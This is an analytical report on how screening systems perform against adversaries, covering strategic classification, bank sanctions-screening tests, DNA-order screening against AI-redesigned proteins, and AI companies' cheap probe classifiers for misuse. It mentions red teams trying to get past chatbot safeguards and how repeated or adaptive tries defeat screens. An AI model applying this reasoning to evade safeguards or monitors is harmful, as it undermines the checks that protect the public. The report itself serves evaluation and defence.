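The screen itself causes some drift. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) calls the actions of adversaries the primary source of drift in detecting computer break-ins. According to *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* (2018), online fraudsters adapt even faster than shops do, and may respond to a new defence by finding another weakness or another target. The shop's alerts fall in both cases, in the first because the screen has stopped working and in the second because it deters fraud.

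Recall on a fixed test set is an average over past behaviour, weighted by how common each kind of case used to be. Suppose 80% of past dangerous cases were of a kind the screen catches 99% of the time, 15% were of a kind it catches 90% of the time, and 5% were of a kind it catches 40% of the time. Its recall on a test with this mix is about 95%. If everyone switched to the last kind, recall would fall to 40% without any change to the software.

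Recall can fall even if nobody studies the screen or changes their methods. Suppose everyone the screen catches gives up, and everyone who gets through does the same thing again. The screen has removed most of the people it was good at catching, so the third kind rises from 5% of the first round to 57% of the second, and recall falls from 95% to 63%.

A developer who wants to know how the screen will perform against a determined adversary should therefore report the lowest recall for any kind of case as well as the average. Even the lowest figure covers only the kinds of case in the test. To find other kinds, researchers have tested DNA screens with redesigned proteins, and AI companies hire people, called red teams, to try to get past a chatbot's safeguards.

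Adversaries can also try more than once. If the screen catches each try independently with probability *r*, the chance that at least one of *n* tries gets through is 1 − *r*ⁿ. At 95% recall, that chance is 64% for 20 tries.

| Recall per try | 1 try | 5 tries | 20 tries | 100 tries |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 99% | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 10% |

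The 64% figure assumes that the tries are independent, which may not hold. Someone who sends an identical case to the same software 20 times will normally get the same answer each time, so the chance stays at 5%. Someone who learns from each refusal may have a much better chance than 64%. The number of tries also depends on the setting. A chatbot user can make 20 requests in an hour, but few people could apply for 20 bank accounts without attracting attention.

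If a company bans an account the first time the screen flags it, an adversary with one account has only a 5% chance of success, because the first try must get through. An adversary with 20 accounts gets 20 first tries, and the chance that at least one gets through is 64% again. The value of a ban therefore depends on how hard it is to open another account, so a company that checks identities gains much more from banning than one that asks only for an email address.

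Harmless users also get banned, and they may make many more requests than adversaries do. The next table assumes a recall of 95%, a false-positive rate of 1% per request and independent errors.

| Rule | Chance that an adversary with one account gets something through in 20 tries | Chance that a harmless user loses the account within 100 requests |
|---|---:|---:|
| No bans | 64% | 0% |
| Ban at the third flag | 14% | 8% |
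| Ban at the first flag | 5% | 63% |

The strictest rule would ban most of the company's regular customers. With a false-positive rate of 0.01%, it would ban only 1% of them. Fewer false alarms can therefore improve security as well as convenience, because the company can then act on a single flag. Having a person carefully review each account before banning it would also spare many harmless users.

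Economists and computer scientists study such responses under the name *strategic classification*. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) describes it as a repeated game. An institution announces a classifier, and people change the features it uses if a better result is worth the effort or expense. The institution tries to choose a classifier that will still work after people respond. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (2024) traces the idea to work by Brückner and Scheffer in 2011 and by Hardt and others in 2016.

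Suppose a lender wants borrowers whose credit score would be at least 700 without manipulation, but anyone can easily add up to 20 points without becoming more likely to repay. If the lender raises the requirement to 720, people at 690 can no longer qualify, but honest borrowers at 705 have to spend effort gaining 15 meaningless points. Protecting a classifier against manipulation can therefore burden people it was never meant to reject.

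Features that people can't change without changing the outcome are more reliable. In lending, someone who pays off debts looks safer and is safer. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (2026) shows that classifiers that use the causes of an outcome can still perform well after people adapt, whereas features that are only correlated with it become less informative. This may partly explain why AlignmentCheck, which judges whether an action serves the user's request, did better on a new benchmark than detectors that had learned a benchmark's wording. Abbasi and colleagues consider that explanation plausible but say their study can't establish it.

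Most of this theory assumes that people know exactly how the classifier works. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and lets the institution publish true but incomplete information. It shows that people's best response can then be computationally intractable to find, and that partial disclosure can help qualified people pass without helping unqualified people enough to pass too. Sanctions screening already works somewhat like this, because the lists are public but each bank chooses its own threshold. Secrecy protects a threshold less well when people can keep trying, though, since every acceptance or refusal reveals something about it.

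## What have public tests of sanctions and export screening shown?

Financial regulators in Sweden, Finland and Britain have tested the software that banks use to look for sanctioned customers, and researchers at the US Federal Reserve have tested whether language models would do better. All of these tests started from names or addresses on sanctions lists. Exporters also have to judge what goods are for and where they will end up, which these tests don't cover.

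### How software compares two names

A sanctions list entry gives a name and often aliases, addresses or a birth date. Before comparing a customer with the entry, a bank's software may standardize both names, for example by removing punctuation and writing out abbreviations. It then calculates a similarity score, often from 0 to 100, and alerts an analyst if the score reaches the bank's threshold.

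Most banks score names by *fuzzy matching*, which compares letters rather than meaning. One common method counts the character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one name into the other, then divides by the length of the longer name. *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025) gives the example of Mellat Insurance Company, which is the same company as "Mellat Ins. Co." but a different one from "Mellot Insurance Corp." The table shows each name's score by this method before and after the software writes out "Co." and "Corp." in full.

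| Compared with "Mellat Insurance Company" | Same company? | Score as written | Score after tidying |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Mellat Ins. Co. | Yes | 54 | 75 |
| Mellot Insurance Corp. | No | 79 | 71 |

When the names are compared as written, the wrong company scores far higher than the right one, because the abbreviations change more letters than the different name does. Tidying the names puts the right company slightly ahead. At thresholds of 80 to 95, which Allen and Hatfield consider realistic, this method would raise no alert for either name and so would miss the sanctioned company. Other methods ignore word order or give more weight to the start of a name, but in Allen and Hatfield's test the four common methods still gave similar average scores to true variants and near misses.

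### Regulators' tests of banks

In 2024 Sweden's financial regulator, Finansinspektionen, gave 19 banks 5,000 names from the UN and EU sanctions lists to run through their own software, using their own settings. *In-depth analysis of banks' systems for sanctions screening* (Finansinspektionen, 2024) reports how many names the systems found, both as officially spelled and after the testers altered them.

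| Recall | Official spelling | Altered spelling |
|---|---:|---:|
| Customer screening, average | 86.3% | 63.9% |
| Customer screening, median | 99.3% | 73.4% |
| Payment screening, average | 96.1% | 88.4% |
| Payment screening, median | 98.2% | 92.4% |

No system found every name, even with the official spelling. Banks' results differed much more with altered names. The best customer system found 96% of these, and the worst found 5%.

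Four banks with some of the worst results used the same customer system. They objected that the test was unfair because their software could only check registered customers and the test file didn't separate first names from last names. Finansinspektionen replied that a system that can't handle data in the format of the official lists is itself a risk. Both points are reasonable, but these four banks lowered the averages. Without them, the customer systems would have found roughly 94% of the official spellings and 72% of the altered ones, so other banks' systems also missed altered names.

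Larger banks generally did better, so weighting each bank by its number of customers raises average recall on altered names in customer screening from 64% to 74%. The higher figure describes screening at the typical customer's bank, but a sanctioned person can choose a small bank.

Some failures had little to do with fuzzy matching. The regulator also tested whether payment systems recognised the identification codes of seven sanctioned banks. Each code is unique, so the software only has to look for an exact match. On average the systems found five of the seven, and three systems found none.

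The Swedish regulator measured false alarms by running 200 names that were on neither list through the systems. Customer systems flagged 4.9% of them on average and payment systems 6.0%. One bank had left other sanctions lists switched on and flagged 51.5% in customer screening. Without that bank, the customer average would be about 2.6%. These rates are rough because a sample of 200 is too small to measure a false-positive rate far below 1%, and because the result depends on how closely the names resembled listed ones, which the regulator doesn't describe.

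Finland's financial supervisor ran a similar test on 17 firms. FIN-FSA (2026) found that most systems did well on official spellings. On altered names, it rated only seven firms as good at customer screening and only five as good at payment screening. Eight firms did poorly on Finland's own list of frozen assets or missed it entirely, though only nine names in the test came from that list. Firms that outsourced system maintenance did worse on both official and altered spellings. The public summary gives ratings without the underlying recall figures, so outsiders can't compare Finnish banks with Swedish ones.

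In Britain, the FCA reported in May 2026 that 90% of alerts in its tests correctly identified the sanctioned party when the name matched exactly, and 75% when the spelling varied slightly. As worded, these figures describe precision, the share of alerts that were right, but the rest of the passage is about names that systems failed to detect, so the FCA may well mean recall. If so, the results are close to the Swedish ones. The FCA traced some misses to how systems imported and formatted names, and several firms had to ask their software supplier why a name had raised no alert.

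### Starling Bank

Starling, a British online bank, introduced automated sanctions screening in 2017. Because of a wrong setting, the software compared individual customers only with listed people who were British citizens or lived in Britain. Those listed people made up 39 of the 3,088 on the British list, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024).

The system raised no sanctions alerts for individual customers between July 2022 and the end of January 2023, even though Starling had about 3.5 million customers and Britain was extending its sanctions on Russia. The bank didn't track the number of alerts and had no record of ever testing the system, so it didn't investigate the lack of alerts until its compliance staff reviewed the whole process in January 2023. In March 2021 the FCA had already written to Starling that the bank was checking customers only against listed people with known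 links to Britain, and that it had given little reason for accepting the risk.

Starling corrected the setting in February 2023 and screened all its customers again. This produced about 48,000 alerts, one for every 73 customers. At least one listed person had opened an account since December 2019. If that person was the only one among 3.5 million customers, a screen that flagged nobody would have been 99.99997% accurate.

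The faulty screen's recall is harder to estimate. It would have been at most 1.3% if everyone on the list had been equally likely to bank with Starling, but people with British ties are more likely to want a British account. The FCA doesn't report how many of the 48,000 alerts were true matches, so the precision of the corrected screen isn't public.

Starling had also screened payments with a tool designed for screening customers. When it went back over 3,988,143 payments, it got 795,712 alerts, or about one for every five payments. It reported potential breaches to the authorities. The FCA fined the bank almost £29 million, partly for these failures and partly for opening accounts for 49,183 high-risk customers after agreeing not to.

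A low alert count can mean that a bank's screening software is precise, that the bank has no sanctioned customers, or that the software is checking almost nothing. Starling screened its customers every 14 days, so a single test customer with the name of any of the 3,049 sanctioned people its software missed would have exposed the fault within two weeks.

### Are more than 90% of alerts false?

Articles about sanctions screening often state that over 90% of alerts are false. Zyphe, a vendor, puts the industry's "false-positive rate" above 90%, though this figure is the share of alerts that are false. ACAMS Today's *Instant Payments* attributes a figure of "up to 90%" to the consultancy McKinsey, but for transaction monitoring systems, which mostly look for suspicious payment patterns, not names on a list.

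A better source is the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022), for which the Commission consulted payment companies directly. The companies estimated that as many as 99.8% of the payments their software flagged were false alarms. This estimate is first-hand, but it did not come from an audit of their alerts. EU lawmakers were more cautious in the regulation that followed, writing only that "the large majority" of flagged transactions involve nobody on a sanctions list, as quoted in Hogan Lovells' *The Instant Payment Regulation and EU restricted party screening*.

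The Commission was concerned about instant payments, which have to arrive within ten seconds. An analyst can't check an alert that quickly, so companies reject any instant payment their software flags. Eleven companies reported rejecting between 0.4% and 9.4% of cross-border instant payments, with an average of 3.5%. Europeans made about 15 million of these payments in 2020, so a 3.5% rejection rate would mean about 525,000 rejected payments a year. If 99.8% of those rejections were false alarms, about 1,050 payments involved a listed party, or one in 14,000 of all cross-border instant payments. The estimate is rough because it combines figures from different companies, but it shows that nearly all of a screen's alerts can be false even when it flags only a few percent of payments.

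British data point the same way. Since 2022, 95% of screening firms had found no true customer match, meaning their analysts had judged every customer alert to be false. Analysts may have wrongly dismissed some true matches, so these figures may slightly exaggerate how often the software is wrong. The claim that over 90% of alerts are false is probably correct for most banks, but it rests on industry estimates, not a regulator's measurements.

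The EU responded with a 2024 regulation that requires companies offering instant payments to check their own customers at least once a day and immediately after any change to the EU lists, as FIN-FSA explains. According to HFW's *SEPA and instant payments*, this replaces the screening of each transaction. One check a day covers all of a customer's payments, and a bank can use the birth date and other details in its records. But the EU now depends more on customer screening, which found only 64% of altered names in the Swedish test, compared with 88% for payment screening.

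### What language models could change

Allen and Hatfield, who work at the Federal Reserve Board, took 260 names of organisations and 429 street addresses from the US sanctions lists. They paired each one with an identical copy, a true variant, a near miss and an unrelated entry. This produced 2,756 pairs, half of which were true matches. The language model GPT-4o helped write the variants and near misses, and the researchers reviewed its output.

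Eight other language models rated each pair from 0 to 100. Four were larger models (Claude 4 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large and Nova Pro), and four were smaller ones from the same companies. All eight are more than a year old, so current models may do better. The strongest competitor was a program that tidied the text and chose between several fuzzy-matching methods. On average, at thresholds from 80 to 95, the larger models raised 92% fewer false alarms than this program and found 11% more of the true matches. The smaller models raised 80% fewer false alarms than the program and found about as many true matches as the larger models.

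The 11% gain is relative, not 11 percentage points. Even if the language models found every true match, the fuzzy-matching program found at most about 90% of them.

If false alarms fall to 8% of their previous number and detections rise by 11%, a bank gets about one-fourteenth as many false alarms for each real match, whatever the base rate. How many false alarms remain depends on the bank's starting point. The next table applies the study's improvements to a bank with a million customers, of whom 100 are sanctioned. The bank starts at the Swedish averages for customer screening, a false-positive rate of 4.9% and a recall of 63.9% on altered names.

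| | Existing software | Smaller language models | Larger language models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sanctioned customers flagged | 64 | 71 | 71 |
| False alarms | 48,995 | 9,799 | 3,920 |
| False alarms per real match | 767 | 138 | 55 |
| Precision | 0.13% | 0.7% | 1.8% |

With the larger models, analysts would have about 4,000 alerts to review instead of 49,000, but more than 98% of those 4,000 would still be false. Leaving out the Swedish bank with the unusual settings would raise the share of alerts that are real only to about 3.3%. The larger models would cut false alarms by 92%, but the cut would have to be about 99.9% for half of the alerts to be real.

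The smaller models in the table cut false alarms by 80%, leaving 20% of them, while the larger models cut them by 92%, leaving 8%. Allen and Hatfield describe the two groups as comparable, but a bank that chose the smaller models would have about two and a half times as many false alarms to review.

Improvements in matching pairs of names may not carry over to screening customers, because a bank compares each customer with thousands of entries and one wrong match is enough to raise an alert. With 3,088 names on the list, a method that wrongly matches one pair in 100,000 would still flag about 3% of harmless customers if its errors were independent. Half of the non-matching pairs in the study were near misses, but nearly all the pairs a bank compares are unrelated, so a model's usefulness depends heavily on how rarely it wrongly matches unrelated names.

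Speed is another obstacle. The larger models took an average of 180 seconds to rate 400 pairs, while fuzzy matching took about seven thousandths of a second. At the models' speed, comparing one customer with 3,088 names one after another would take 23 minutes. Rating the 48,000 alerts from Starling's second screening, with one comparison each, would take about six hours. Language models are therefore much more practical as a second stage.

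Allen and Hatfield tested such an arrangement, in which fuzzy matching dismissed pairs that scored below 45, accepted those above 98, and left the rest for a language model to rate. This cut the running time by 45% with almost no change in accuracy, and using only the fastest of the larger models halved the time again. They chose the two limits after looking at how pairs in the study had scored, so a bank with other data might need different ones. Such a bank might also save more time, because most of its pairs would be easy to dismiss.

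The language models gave most pairs a score close to 0 or 100, so their results hardly changed between thresholds of 80 and 95. This makes the choice of threshold less critical, but a bank probably can't find many more matches by lowering it a little.

The study left out individuals' names because judging different spellings of the same sound was beyond its scope. In Sweden, customer systems found 98% of organisations under their official names but only 83% of people. The study also used entries from only ten countries, whose main languages all use the Roman alphabet. Many names on the US lists come from Russian, Arabic, Chinese or Farsi, and Allen and Hatfield warn that tidying such names is less reliable.

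No test of name matching covers concealed ownership. When a sanctioned person controls a company whose name appears on no list, the software correctly gives the name a low score, but the bank still has a sanctioned customer. If 40 of 100 sanctioned customers were companies of this kind, a perfect name matcher would find only the other 60, a recall of 60%. The FCA found that firms struggled to identify owners behind several layers of companies. Some firms, or their suppliers, add companies they suspect are controlled by sanctioned people to their own lists.

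### Judging goods and destinations

An exporter checking a buyer's name faces the same difficulties as a bank, so the results above are a reasonable guide to how well the software will work. The other parts of export screening require different evidence.

| Question | What the exporter can examine | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the buyer on a list? | Name, address and registration details | Proof of the buyer's identity |
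| Are the goods controlled? | Product description and technical data | An engineer's comparison with the control list |
| Will the buyer use them as stated? | The buyer's business and past orders | A visit to the buyer after delivery |
| Will they stay in the stated country? | The route and the companies along it | Tracing the goods after delivery |

A pump might be legal to sell to a brewery but not to a weapons programme, so the product alone doesn't show whether a sale is dangerous. The buyer's name may not show it either. A name screen will correctly pass an unlisted trading company in a third country, even if that company later resells the goods to a sanctioned country. If 30 of 100 illegal exports go directly to listed buyers, perfect name matching would catch only those 30, whatever its test score.

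The first two questions can be answered at the time of the sale, but the last two concern what happens later. In an *end-use check*, officials visit a buyer before or after the goods arrive to find out whether the stated use is genuine. Visits to suspicious buyers don't show how many of the other buyers diverted their goods, just as a bank's investigations of its own alerts don't show what those alerts missed. Random visits could help, as random inspections helped customs offices in the simulations described earlier, but only if diversion is fairly common.

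British banks and insurers face similar questions because they are not allowed to finance or insure prohibited trade. The FCA found that they often had only partial information about a transaction, and that their controls were less developed for trade sanctions than for financial sanctions. Only a small proportion of the suspected breaches they reported concerned trade. As with Starling's missing alerts, the low proportion may mean that few trade breaches occurred or that firms detected few of them.

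In one of the FCA's cases, a bank's monitoring system flagged a repeat payment between two parties whose names had not revealed a problem. The bank confirmed that the payment was for controlled goods ultimately bound for Russia. Its staff then searched past transactions and found a similar one that had passed screening because a logistics company in a third country had obscured the destination. In another case, an insurer had a customer's written assurances about a cargo of oil products, but later found inconsistencies and checked them against data on the ship's movements. It couldn't resolve its doubts and reported the matter.

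AI may be able to speed up these checks, which combine several sources of information. The FCA reported in May 2026 that some firms, particularly those with large trade-finance businesses, were exploring automation and AI to find anomalies in trade documents with less manual work. The FCA gave no recall, false-positive rate or precision for these tools, or for any other check on goods and destinations. A bank could test such a tool on past shipments that investigators traced to a sanctioned country, using lawful shipments of the same goods along the same routes as hard negatives.

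## What have public tests of DNA order screening shown?

A company that makes DNA knows the exact sequence it is selling and who ordered it. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* recommends screening both. Public tests have mostly covered sequence screening.

### How companies check an order

DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called nucleotides, and many stretches of it are instructions for building proteins. Screening software compares the sequence a customer orders with databases of known pathogens and toxins and flags matches above a threshold, according to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*. It can compare the DNA itself and the protein it encodes. Many systems also compare the order with harmless sequences to see whether it is more similar to those or to the pathogens and toxins.

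A flagged order goes to an expert, who decides whether the match is real and whether the customer has a good reason to want the DNA. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) describes this review. The reviewer looks up the customer's publications, patents and institution, and may ask for a grant award or a biosafety approval. Customers often have a good reason, since work on vaccines and diagnostic tests can require DNA from dangerous pathogens.

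A "dangerous case" can therefore mean an order for a hazardous sequence or an order from someone who intends harm. Almost every published figure is based on the first meaning. A screen could have excellent results by that standard even if it has never processed an order from a malicious customer.

### Flag rates, review costs and malicious orders

Companies' software flags about 5% of orders, and reviewing one flag can take several hours, according to *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* (2024).

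SecureDNA, a newer system, has much lower rates. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2026) describe this free automated screen, which they built, in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*. They ran it on more than 150,000 sequences that companies in the United States, Europe and China had already made. It matched 0.85% of the sequences to a controlled organism or a human virus, and would have refused 0.27% of the total unless the customer had authorisation. Thirty of those refusals, about 7%, were false alarms.

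Baum and colleagues estimate that legitimate laboratories worldwide make about 50 requests a day for hazardous sequences, and that screening would flag these alongside four false alarms. The precision for hazardous sequences is therefore about 93%. The precision for malicious orders is probably close to zero, because they expect the correct matches to come from legitimate laboratories.

They also report that the system missed none of the controlled sequences in the sample. But the manual checks they describe covered only sequences the system had matched, so their evidence on misses is weaker than their evidence on false alarms.

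The older figure of 5% counts orders, while SecureDNA's figures count sequences, and one order can contain many. If an order has six sequences, each with an independent 0.85% chance of a match, the order has a 5% chance of at least one match. The two figures also come from different software with different lists, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the improvement is real.

Screening software is fairly cheap, but reviewing a flagged order generally takes highly skilled labour, as AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) points out. Acelas and colleagues cite costs of £0.53 to check a flagged order's sequence and £73 to check the customer. In their own test, two experts took 15.6 minutes per customer, which cost about $14. This was much cheaper than £73 partly because the experts only gathered public information and made a first decision, without writing to the customer or checking any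 documents sent in reply.

The best AI model in that test cost $1.18 per customer, including human review of its report. It was right on 90.2% of the checks and the experts on 89.0%, but with only 41 customers the study could not reliably detect a difference smaller than about ten percentage points. All 41 profiles were based on real researchers who weren't trying to deceive anyone. When Acelas and colleagues tried one fabricated customer, all ten AI set-ups caught most of the warning signs, but eight accepted a false claim. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

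Very little is known about how many orders are malicious. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a large DNA company, said in 2025 that "close to zero" people had tried to produce malicious proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. His figure is an informed impression rather than a count, and it can't include anyone the companies failed to notice. Without a count, nobody can calculate the precision of a DNA screen for malicious orders.

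If one order in a million is malicious and the screen flags 5% of all orders, reviewers would have to examine 50,000 flagged orders for each malicious one, at a cost of about £3.7 million. If the screen flagged only 0.27% of orders, the cost would be about £200,000. Either sum is small compared with the cost of an epidemic, but the companies that screen would have to pay it, and their competitors may not screen at all.

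### The test with redesigned proteins

Most screens detect hazards by their resemblance to known ones. AI programs for protein design can change much of a protein's sequence while keeping its predicted shape, so a screen might not recognise the result. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) tested four screening tools for this weakness in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science*. They used open-source design programs to generate about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins. The variants existed only as computer files.

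The tools flagged nearly all of the original proteins but missed thousands of the variants, though some tools did better than others. The toolmakers then wrote patches during the project. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier account of the work by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, reports an average detection rate of 97% after the patches.

News coverage often shortened this result to "3% of variants slipped through", which leaves out two qualifications. The 97% detection rate covers only the variants that computer measures rated as more likely to work like the original protein, not all 76,000. It is also an average across the tools, but an order normally passes through only one company's screen. As with recall on different kinds of case, the lowest rate matters more than the average when someone trying to evade screening can choose which company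 to order from.

Recall on the original proteins was a poor guide to recall on redesigned ones because the originals are much easier to catch. A known toxin matches its own database entry almost perfectly, so a tool can catch it with nearly any reasonable threshold, and the test mostly shows whether the database is complete. A redesigned protein has no entry, so a tool can flag it only if its matching rule tolerates large differences. Two tools could therefore both catch every known sequence and still perform very differently on redesigned ones.

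All four tools had already recognised 50-nucleotide pieces of known hazardous sequences. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) then tested the patched tools on pieces of redesigned ones. On pieces of about that length, two tools did about as well as on whole sequences, a third missed many hazardous pieces, and the fourth raised many false alarms. Other versions of the last two did better.

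The researchers scored each tool with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines true and false positives and negatives into a number from −1, when every label is wrong, to 1, when every label is right. At 50 nucleotides, the scores ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8. Like precision, this measure depends on the base rate. The test had 5,505 hazardous sequences and 1,036 harmless ones, so 84% were hazardous. A tool with 97% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would score 0.91 on that mix, but 0.10 if one sequence in 10,000 were hazardous.

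The choice of test cases also favoured the tools. Apart from the original proteins, the hazardous set contained only sequences that at least three of the four tools had flagged when tested whole. The study therefore shows how well the tools detect pieces of sequences that most of them could recognise, but not pieces of sequences they had missed.

The false-alarm rate is also unknown. A tool that tolerates larger differences is likely to flag more harmless relatives of dangerous proteins, and the test included too few harmless sequences to rule out a serious increase. A tool that raised no false alarms on the 1,036 harmless sequences could still have a false-positive rate of up to 0.3%, or almost 3,000 false alarms per million harmless sequences. Most of the harmless sequences in the test were computer-designed, so the rate on ordinary orders could be quite different.

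### Would the redesigned proteins work?

A variant that passes the screen is dangerous only if it still does what the original protein did. The *Science* study could not show whether the variants did, because the team made no proteins. The team relied on predicted shapes, which don't guarantee that a protein works.

NIST, the US standards institute, worked with Microsoft and Twist Bioscience to test in the laboratory whether proteins redesigned by AI still work, using harmless proteins as stand-ins for dangerous ones. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) found that the design programs could produce variants with a predicted structure similar to the original protein's, but that the variants did not necessarily keep its activity. They concluded that the design systems of the time could not reliably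 rewrite a protein so that it both kept working and escaped detection. Testing the variants also took considerable time, skill and resources.

This makes the undetected 3% less alarming, because many of those variants might not work. It also makes the 97% harder to interpret, because if the computer measures are a weak guide to which variants work, the screens' recall on working variants is unknown. That recall could well be higher than 97%, since a protein that changes less is more likely to keep working and easier to recognise, but the stand-in experiment doesn't provide that figure for any real hazard.

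The laboratory result is also more than a year old. NIST has since measured the activity of over 30,000 enzyme variants from seven AI models and found that performance differed between approaches. It measured about 40,000 more in just over two months in a separate project with the company Profluent Bio, so regular retesting is practical.

Assessments differ somewhat on how well the screens are keeping up. In July 2026, Wittmann and colleagues judged patched tools effective against widely used design programs but warned that better programs could make the tools ineffective. The funder Sentinel Bio was less confident in November. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) wrote that AI agents' abilities may make many current screening protocols inadequate without further patches. Both assessments could be right, because some companies may not use a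 patched tool.

A longer-term solution is to predict what a sequence does instead of checking what it resembles. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes starting with toxins, as the easiest case, then moving to more complex functions of pathogens. According to Wittmann and colleagues, no such system was ready for use in July 2026.

### Shared test sets and covert orders

Companies can compare their screens only if they test them on the same sequences. Besides the set of 999 sequences described earlier, they can use a monthly test that NIST has run since August 2025 and describes in *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*. Each month's set has 1,000 sequences: 200 hazardous, 200 harmless and 600 that don't count towards the score. A company labels each sequence "flag" or "no flag" and sends the labels to one of three partner organisations for scoring. NIST receives the anonymised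 results.

| Measure | Median result, July 2026 | Pass mark |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recall | 96.75% | above 95% |
| Accuracy | 97.88% | above 75% |

Accuracy is more informative in this test than in real traffic because half of the scored sequences are hazardous. A screen that flags nothing would be 50% accurate here, instead of nearly 100%. A screen that matched both median results would have a false-positive rate of about 1%, as in the earlier example of a million orders. Its rate on ordinary orders could differ, depending on how closely NIST's harmless sequences resemble hazardous ones.

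The pass mark for accuracy is lenient. A screen that catches 191 of the 200 hazardous sequences needs to clear only 110 of the 200 harmless ones, so it could flag 45% of harmless sequences and still pass. The requirement for recall is much stricter, but 200 hazardous sequences are too few to show reliably whether a screen meets it. A screen that catches 97% of them in one month could have a true recall of about 94%. Combining several months of results would give a more precise estimate.

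Companies run this test themselves, so a good score doesn't show that they screen real orders with the same settings or respond properly to a flag. NIST learned more about this from its own purchases. It regularly buys DNA with pieces of viral genomes to make reference materials for diagnostic tests, and from June 2025 it placed such an order with a number of companies. The companies followed up with NIST before supplying the DNA for nine of the twelve orders, but not for the other three.

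Those three aren't necessarily failures. NIST says the company may not have screened the order, may have judged the sequence safe, or may have recognised NIST as a legitimate customer. A company has done its job if it confirms that the customer is a government laboratory before shipping hazardous DNA. The result shows how much companies' procedures vary, but not how many companies would stop a malicious customer.

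Covert orders are planted cases that test a company's staff and procedures as well as its software. Baum and colleagues report that 36 of 38 providers shipped the DNA in one such test, but this count doesn't measure the recall of any one screen.

Monrad and colleagues want 90% of providers to identify hazardous sequences correctly in realistic covert tests by 2030. Because the target is a share of providers rather than of orders, the industry could meet it while one provider in ten still failed, and a malicious customer would need to find only one of those.

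### Who gets to see the results?

For this reason, Monrad and colleagues also want policies and disclosures to leave a bad actor unsure which companies might let an order through. This conflicts with ordinary scientific practice, because outsiders can't check a claim of 97% recall without the test sequences and each tool's results, but a list of missed sequences could help someone evade the screens.

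The *Science* team published its methods and overall rates and restricted the rest. The 2026 paper, which uses variants from the original study, identifies the tools only by number and omits the sequences and each tool's decisions as a potential hazard. Researchers can apply for access through the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva.

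This seems a sensible compromise, but a DNA company can't use the published results to choose the best tool because it doesn't know which number belongs to which product. The people in charge of access are also not entirely independent. IBBIS has developed its own screening tool and is listed among the authors' affiliations, along with several toolmakers and DNA companies. The 97% would be more convincing if an outside body with access to the data and no product to sell had checked it.

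Baum and colleagues tested SecureDNA on real orders that are confidential under agreements with the companies, so other researchers can't easily check its low false-positive rate. Publishing a screen's recall for broad categories of cases, its false-positive rate and the number of test cases would reveal far less than publishing the sequences. Even these figures can be sensitive if they are published with the name of a company that had poor results.

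### Screening rules in late 2026

The US policy of November 2026 comes closest to requiring measured performance. Under the 2024 framework it replaces, companies could choose their own screening software and applied NIST standards where these existed, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. They largely vouched for their own compliance. The new policy requires approved suppliers to send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a NIST-verified screener, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. NIST will also run adversarial tests of screeners and suppliers, according to NTI.

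The policy does not yet set a minimum recall or a maximum false-positive rate, because NIST still has to write the standards. It takes full effect only in October 2027, and NIST's duties depend on funding. 王 reported that Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts this funding is assured. If NIST adopted the pass marks from its monthly test, a screener could be verified even if it flagged almost half of the harmless sequences in that test.

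A research institution that violates the rules can lose its federal funding for up to five years. Bills in both houses of Congress could extend the rules to buyers without federal money. Hopkins argues that US market-access requirements could also lead foreign companies to adopt screening, even without an international agreement.

Britain and the European Union have also put forward screening measures, according to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*. Britain has guidance for companies. The EU's proposed Biotech Act would require companies to assess whether a customer has a legitimate need for hazardous DNA, but it was still a draft in July 2026. No jurisdiction then explicitly required DNA companies to screen their customers, according to Acelas and colleagues. They called for future standards to specify acceptable rates of misses and false alarms. No rule in force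 in the United States, Britain or the EU appears to do so.

The US policy may eventually help estimate the missing base rate. Verified screeners will have to report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will have to report concerns they can't resolve. If the government published yearly totals of both kinds of report, outsiders could see for the first time how many flagged orders remain suspicious after review. The totals would still leave out malicious orders that no screen flagged.

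## What have AI companies published about detecting misuse of their models?

In 2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Reflection AI (which develops the Beam model) all described how they screen for misuse. An AI company has to decide while its model is still writing the answer, often without knowing much about the user, whereas a DNA company can ask a customer for a biosafety approval before it ships anything. The figures below measure different things, and none is a precision measured on live traffic.

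### A cheap classifier and an expensive one

Having a second language model read every conversation can double the computation needed to run the first. Companies therefore screen conversations first with a simpler classifier, often a probe like the one Anthropic uses to check all traffic. A probe is a small formula that reuses numbers the model has already computed, so it adds almost no computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives an example in which a probe needs about 20,000 times fewer operations per word than even a small language model.

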